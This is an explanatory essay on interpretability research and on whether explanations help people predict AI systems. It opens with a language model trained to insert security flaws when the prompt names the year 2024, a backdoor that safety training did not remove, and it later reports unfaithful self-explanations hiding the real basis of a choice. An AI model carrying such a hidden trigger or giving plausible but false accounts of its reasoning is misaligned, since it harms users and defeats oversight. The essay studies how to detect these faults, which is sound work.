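*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but simple probes could later predict when it was active, with an AUC above 0.99. This is good evidence that probes can monitor a known danger, but weaker evidence that they can uncover an unknown one, because the researchers knew that someone had planted the behaviour.

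### Features that nobody asked for

Researchers can also start with a single neuron, rather than a concept, and see which inputs activate it. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate these concepts. It is a second network that takes in the first network's internal numbers, describes them using a large set of possible features, and then rebuilds the original numbers from that description. A common form of its loss is

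loss = (distance between original and rebuilt numbers)² + λ × (sum of feature activities)

The first part is the *reconstruction loss*, which is low when the description is accurate. The second is a *sparsity penalty*, which is low when the description uses few features, and λ sets how much this penalty counts.

Suppose the network's internal numbers are (3, 3). Feature A adds 1 to the first number for each unit of activity, feature B adds 1 to the second, and feature C adds about 0.71 to both. The autoencoder could rebuild (3, 3) by setting A and B to 3 each, or by setting C to about 4.24. The reconstruction loss is 0 either way. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.6 for A and B together but 0.42 for C, so training favours the description with one feature.

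Researchers don't have to specify in advance which features the autoencoder should find, so it can find ones that people had not thought of. They then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do this. If those inputs seem to have nothing in common, the feature could be a concept that only the machine uses or a fault of the autoencoder.

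Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role in the model. They also list features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed. An odd feature that appears with only one seed is probably a poor guide to how the network works. The penalty also rests on the assumption that the network uses the shortest description of its activity, which it may not.

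### From features to a procedure

A list of features doesn't show how they work together as a strategy. *Circuit Tracing* connects them using a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each transcoder feature takes in a model's activity at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the model's neurons at that layer and later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

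Substituting these features for the neurons gives a *replacement model*, which is easier to interpret but not very accurate. In a test with a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word (or part of a word) matched the original's in only half the cases. The test left out the easiest predictions, so the match on ordinary text may be better. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly.

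Researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, with arrows from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the output. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the next feature contributes 1 to that feature's input. The next feature's total input is the sum of all these contributions.

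In one example, the model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Separate paths ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". This is much what a person would expect. Attribution graphs also revealed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, which few people would have predicted. People could describe the features involved, such as "ends in 5", but the model combined them in a new way. Attribution graphs therefore seem well suited to finding unexpected strategies made of familiar parts.

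Attribution graphs also leave out how the model chooses where to direct its attention, even if that choice is the unusual part of its strategy. The method freezes the model's attention, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In the acronym graph, the word "National" had little influence, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affected where the model directed its attention.

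Graphs are also too large to read in full. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and with them a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain only one piece of output text at a time, so they reveal little about a plan that unfolds over several paragraphs.

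The replacement might reach the same output through different steps, so researchers test a graph by changing the original model. They increase or suppress a feature's activity and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results in *Circuit Tracing* were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. The replacement matches the original exactly only at the original activity, and it becomes less reliable as the change gets larger. If a feature changes the output only when researchers push it far beyond its normal range, the test shows that the feature can influence the answer, but not that it did so in the ordinary case. A test that changes nothing is also inconclusive, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a suppressed part.

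### Asthma and pneumonia

All these methods try to explain a model after training. The alternative is to build one that people can read from the start. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why this appealed to a group of researchers in the mid-1990s. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

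A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took the rule to the doctors at their next project meeting. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so dangerous that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment reduced their risk below average. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthma patients home, those patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

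The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have fixed this problem, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they did not know what else might be wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

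risk = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + scores for selected pairs

A doctor can inspect each score as a curve or a small heat map. The model used 46 features and 10 pairs of features, and the data covered 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy compared with them.

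The model learned the asthma pattern again, and a doctor could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before changing anything. The graph for heart rate looked odd because it was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Hospitals had stored normal heart rates as 0, so the records contained no values in that range.

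Users could find an unexpected relationship in the model, but only between features that already had names. Even researchers without medical training found the asthma rule suspicious and could ask the doctors about it. An equally misleading rule about an obscure blood test might have gone unnoticed. This approach also requires inputs that mean something on their own. A separate graph for each pixel of an X-ray would be useless to a radiologist.

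### Stopping for the wrong reason

For images, engineers can make a network detect named concepts first and base its decision only on those. This limits what they can learn from the network, because they see only the concepts they listed. The network may also use those concepts in ways the engineers did not intend.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review research on this problem, which they call a *reasoning shortcut*. In their main example, a network in a self-driving car detects pedestrians and red lights, and a fixed rule makes the car stop if either is present. Engineers train the network only on whether the car should stop, without labelling the pedestrians and lights. The network can get every decision right by reporting a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian or a red light.

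The table shows what happens if engineers later add a rule that lets the car keep driving in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians.

| On the road | What the network reports | Normal decision | Emergency decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
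| Both | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

Training the network only on when to stop allows many such mistakes. It has to report an empty road correctly, but for each of the other three scenes it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will still stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to make perfect decisions, only one of which uses both words correctly.

The car's explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian would be that there was a red light. An engineer who compared it with the video would notice the mistake, but one who looked only at the car's accuracy would not. A formal check that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be unreliable, because the pedestrian detector it depends on does not detect pedestrians. Labelling the concepts during training helps but is expensive, and Marconato and colleagues regard an effective, cheap remedy as an open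 problem. A heat map might be useful, because it could highlight the pedestrian while the written explanation mentioned a light.

Some newer designs do not fix the concepts in advance. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so that every decision passes through the features the autoencoder finds. For each image, the score for a label is exactly the sum of those features' contributions. In one example, a feature for yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Other features responded to ships' masts and to the white stripe on a dog's face, which people could easily name once they saw them, although the dataset's human annotations had not captured them properly.

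An explanation whose terms add up exactly to a model's output can still be uninformative. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) built classifiers that multiply each pixel by a coefficient and add up the results, so the coefficients are both the explanation and part of the last step of the calculation. The simplest version classified pictures of shapes very accurately, but its coefficients were little better than chance at showing where the relevant shape was. The early layers had already computed the answer, and the later ones only passed it on through the coefficients. In versions with later layers better suited to images, the coefficients were much better at locating the shape.

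### Concepts without a human name

Human concepts and a network's concepts may overlap only partly. Probes and lists of named concepts cover only the shared ones. Sparse autoencoders can find others, but people tend to keep the features they can describe. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it. They call concepts that matter to a model but don't fit human categories "underexplored". In one of the few attempts to find such concepts and teach them to people, grandmasters studied concept vectors from AlphaZero.

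With language models, another approach is to give the concept a new word. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes *neologism learning*, a method that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed the same year. The method adds a word to a model's vocabulary for a concept that may differ slightly from the nearest human one. For example, "machine good" could stand for whatever the model treats as a good answer, which a person may not call good. People can then use the word in questions and instructions to the model.

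A new word makes a concept easier to refer to but doesn't explain it. Someone who asks for a "machine good" answer still has to learn from examples what the term means, much as the grandmasters learned from chess positions. Researchers also need some idea of which answers the word should describe. They could begin with those that a model rates unusually highly, but they might never name a concept that affects the model's behaviour only in rare situations.

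Kim and colleagues propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a model converses with its user, keeps track of what the user understands, and offers explanations unprompted. They imagine a chess program teaching a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with quieter positions. The program could introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", set puzzles on it and answer the player's questions. In principle this passes the test better than any other method, because the user doesn't need to know what to ask.

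So far it is a proposal, and the chess tutor is hypothetical. It also relies on models' accounts of themselves, which are often incomplete. A model that adapts to its user might choose the explanation the user will accept most easily, even if another is more faithful. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could alter a model's internal activity during the conversation, ask it to explain what changed, and compare its answer with what they did. In Ferrara's experiment, none of the eight models could tell whether anyone had altered them, which suggests that models would find it difficult to explain such changes without special training.

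Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, and they think directly inspecting a model's internals is better suited to high-stakes uses or models that may be deceptive. Conversations are also hard to evaluate. The user's replies shape the explanation, so two people may learn different things from the same model. Concepts that go beyond what people know are also hard for users to check. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring whether the conversation helps someone do a task better, such as finding a fault in a model more quickly.

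## Do explanations help people predict a machine?

People can like an explanation without learning to predict the machine from it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that users found the concepts in their image classifier more interpretable than those of earlier methods. But someone who recognises a concept may still be unable to predict the classifier's next label, and the direct way to test this is to ask people to predict it.

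### Scoring the guesses

In a typical simulatability test, people study examples of a model's decisions, with or without explanations. They then see new inputs and predict the model's outputs. A prediction counts as correct if it matches what the model did, even when the model was wrong.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees one decision with its explanation, then predicts what the model would do if the input changed, for example if the patient were ten years older.

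People can guess many decisions from common sense, so researchers need to compare predictions made with explanations to predictions made without them. Suppose people predict 80 out of 100 decisions correctly without explanations and 85 with them. The gain is 5 percentage points, and the ratio of the two accuracies is 85 / 80, or about 1.06. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use a third score, the *normalised simulatability gain*:

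gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here it is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so explanations removed a quarter of the mistakes. A reader who sees only "1.06" could get a very different impression of the same result from one who sees only "25%".

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six attribution methods with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw one kind of heat map or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. They made these predictions without heat maps, because a map could reveal a label without teaching them how the classifier worked.

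One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that novices could not tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. As a control, some people saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier. The table shows the percentage of labels people predicted correctly.

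| Images | No map, first round | No map, last round | Unrelated map, last round | Six attribution methods, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 55.7 | 62.9 | 61.4 | 67.9–84.1 |
| Leaves | 70.1 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 79.5–86.3 |
| Foxes | 58.8 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1–62.6 |

Three of the methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights snow gives people almost the whole rule, while a highlighted fox's ear is as ambiguous as a highlighted cat's ear. The maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked alike, which supports this explanation, but with only three tasks, other differences between them are hard to rule out.

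The researchers also scored how faithful each method was by removing the pixels it rated most important and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. Methods with higher scores did not help people more and, if anything, helped slightly less.

### A formula in plain sight

A heat map describes only part of what a classifier does. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a model simple enough to show in full. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added up either two or eight weighted features. Some saw the formula's weights, while others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature formulas gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

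People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the formula did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to follow the formula, which was more accurate than their own final estimates. Yet people who saw the simple formula in full followed it no more closely than others followed the complicated formula, whose predictions were all they saw.

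The formula also made a mistake that people should have been able to spot from its weights. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In a later experiment they pointed out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

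### Accepting advice, right or wrong

An operator usually wants to predict a machine to make better decisions with it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured those decisions directly. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The participants received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were.

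In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the advice was right and fell when it was wrong.

This may explain why earlier trials were more encouraging. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people spotted fake reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. When advice is that good, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise their score, even if they learn nothing about when to doubt the AI.

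The same pattern appears in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of a much larger set of experiments, 106 in all, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Its measure, *Hedges' g*, is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If whichever did better alone averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 means the combination averaged 77.7.

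On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (an overall effect of −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07), though they did better than people working without AI (0.64). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

One experiment in the review produced both outcomes. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

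Neither the AI's explanations nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference across the experiments. The experiments varied enormously, so a particular explanation might still help in a particular job. They also predate today's language models. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In tasks such as writing or drawing, the average effect of combining them was positive (0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

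### Explanations from language models

Recent trials mostly test the explanations that language models give for their own answers, and many use other language models in place of human predictors. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain why, and five other models would then predict its answer for a second patient who differed in one or two respects.

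Every model's explanations helped on average, with a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5% (3.8 to 10.8 percentage points). But most of the benefit did not depend on the explanation coming from the model being predicted. Substituting an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer reduced the gain for the GPT-5 family only from 35.9% to 31.7%. A sensible argument for an answer apparently helps a predictor even when it comes from a model with no access to how the original decided.

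The benefit may also be limited to well-defined cases. Operators have more need to anticipate unusual behaviour and mistakes, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied using open-ended prompts. The ordinary explanations of two Qwen models did not help predictors. After researchers trained the models to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

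In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as models. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation and then after seeing it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

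Hong and Roth's results do not support their conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. Accuracy did not change for one of the seven kinds of altered question and fell for another. The overall gain is about 14 correct predictions in 700. If the predictions were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference that large. The explanation always came second, so part of any improvement could come from thinking about the question again. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a larger trial with newer models might find a bigger effect. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it was far out of proportion to the rise in accuracy.

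Language models that took the same test improved by 15 to 32 percentage points on average. These figures aren't strictly comparable with people's, because the models also had to decide whether the answer could be inferred. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for human participants.

A language model may predict a classifier's output without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers on examples where the classifier was right half the time, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they had seen only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They seem to have solved the task themselves and made some of the same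 mistakes as the classifier.

Poché and colleagues also compared two explanations of how a classifier recognised texts about dentists. One, from a sparse autoencoder, listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". The other listed words about professors and scholarship as evidence against the label. Both led to an average score of 71.2%, so the test did not distinguish a helpful description from an unhelpful one. Such a test is a poor basis for concluding that a new interpretability method will help operators.

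### True but unhelpful, plausible but false

The simplest reason a true explanation fails is that it is too long. The eight weights of the apartment formula described it perfectly, yet people who saw them were worse at predicting it. People may also have too little time to read an explanation. A soldier in a convoy may have only a second or two before a driverless truck swerves, which is not enough to read even one sentence about why.

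Many explanations also cover only the case they explain. One of Hong and Roth's participants read GPT-4's explanation of whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, which relied on "all conditions" aligning. A new question changed one of the conditions, and the participant could not tell whether the answer would change too. Explanations worked better when they gave a general criterion that the new question also mentioned.

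The explanation may use ideas the reader lacks. Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's principle that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. A chess player who has never thought about pawn structure will get little from an accurate account of a subtle pawn sacrifice. Teaching the missing idea first could solve this, but the explanation would then require a course of lessons.

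An unfaithful explanation in familiar terms can do more damage, because it gives the reader a rule to apply. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted the second choice wrongly and had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

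Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. People who check whether an explanation seems reasonable to them will catch an absurd one, but not a plausible one like GPT-5.2's.

Colin and colleagues claim that a wrong explanation is worse than none, based on their results with unrelated heat maps, but those results were mixed. In the last round, people who saw these maps did much worse on the foxes, about the same on the huskies and slightly better on the leaves.

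### Other ways to make a machine predictable

Practice with feedback requires no explanation and does not affect the machine's performance. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people without heat maps improved by 8.5 percentage points on the leaves after studying only 15 labelled images, but did not improve on the foxes. Practice seems to work when the machine follows a pattern that people can see, as it did in the assembly-line game with Marvin. However, practice takes time, and operators make mistakes while learning. They may have to go through this again when the machine is updated.

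A developer who knows the pattern in a machine's errors can tell users about it. Telling players that Marvin was wrong about small circles would have spared them dozens of rounds of trial and error. The warnings about unusual apartments similarly directed people's attention to cases where the formula was likely to fail. The machine's accuracy stays the same, but it does less of the work because people must handle the cases outside its limits. Finding those limits is harder than stating them. In 2022, KataGo's developers could have warned users about rings of stones, but not about attacks that nobody had found yet.

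A machine can also report how likely it is to be right. Its confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80%. A number is much quicker to read than an explanation, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment it was just as useful. Displaying the number doesn't have to change the machine's decisions, though a hospital that sends every case below 90% to a doctor will need more doctors. Confidence is least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, such as KataGo's games against the ring attack.

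The most direct approach is to train a machine to do what people expect. The chess program Maia, introduced in 2020, learned from ordinary players' online games to choose the move a person had made, whether or not it was good. It has separate versions for different skill levels. Maia resembles the part of AlphaGo that predicted human moves, but lacks the search that let AlphaGo choose different moves. It matches the human move about half the time, more often than programs built to win. But it plays only roughly as well as the people it learned from, far below the strongest programs.

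How much this would reduce accuracy elsewhere depends on how often the machine is right when it disagrees with people. Suppose a program and an operator answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 10, and the program is right on 8 of those. Training the program to answer as the operator would makes it perfectly predictable, but it would lose 8 correct answers and gain 2, a net loss of 6. If it were right on only 5 of the 10, its accuracy would not change.

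Sometimes predictability and performance improve together. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision networks on human judgements of how similar objects are, and the networks also became better at several recognition tasks. However, the researchers did not train the networks to copy people's decisions. A machine that copies decisions will also learn people's mistakes, and an operator who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to notice it.
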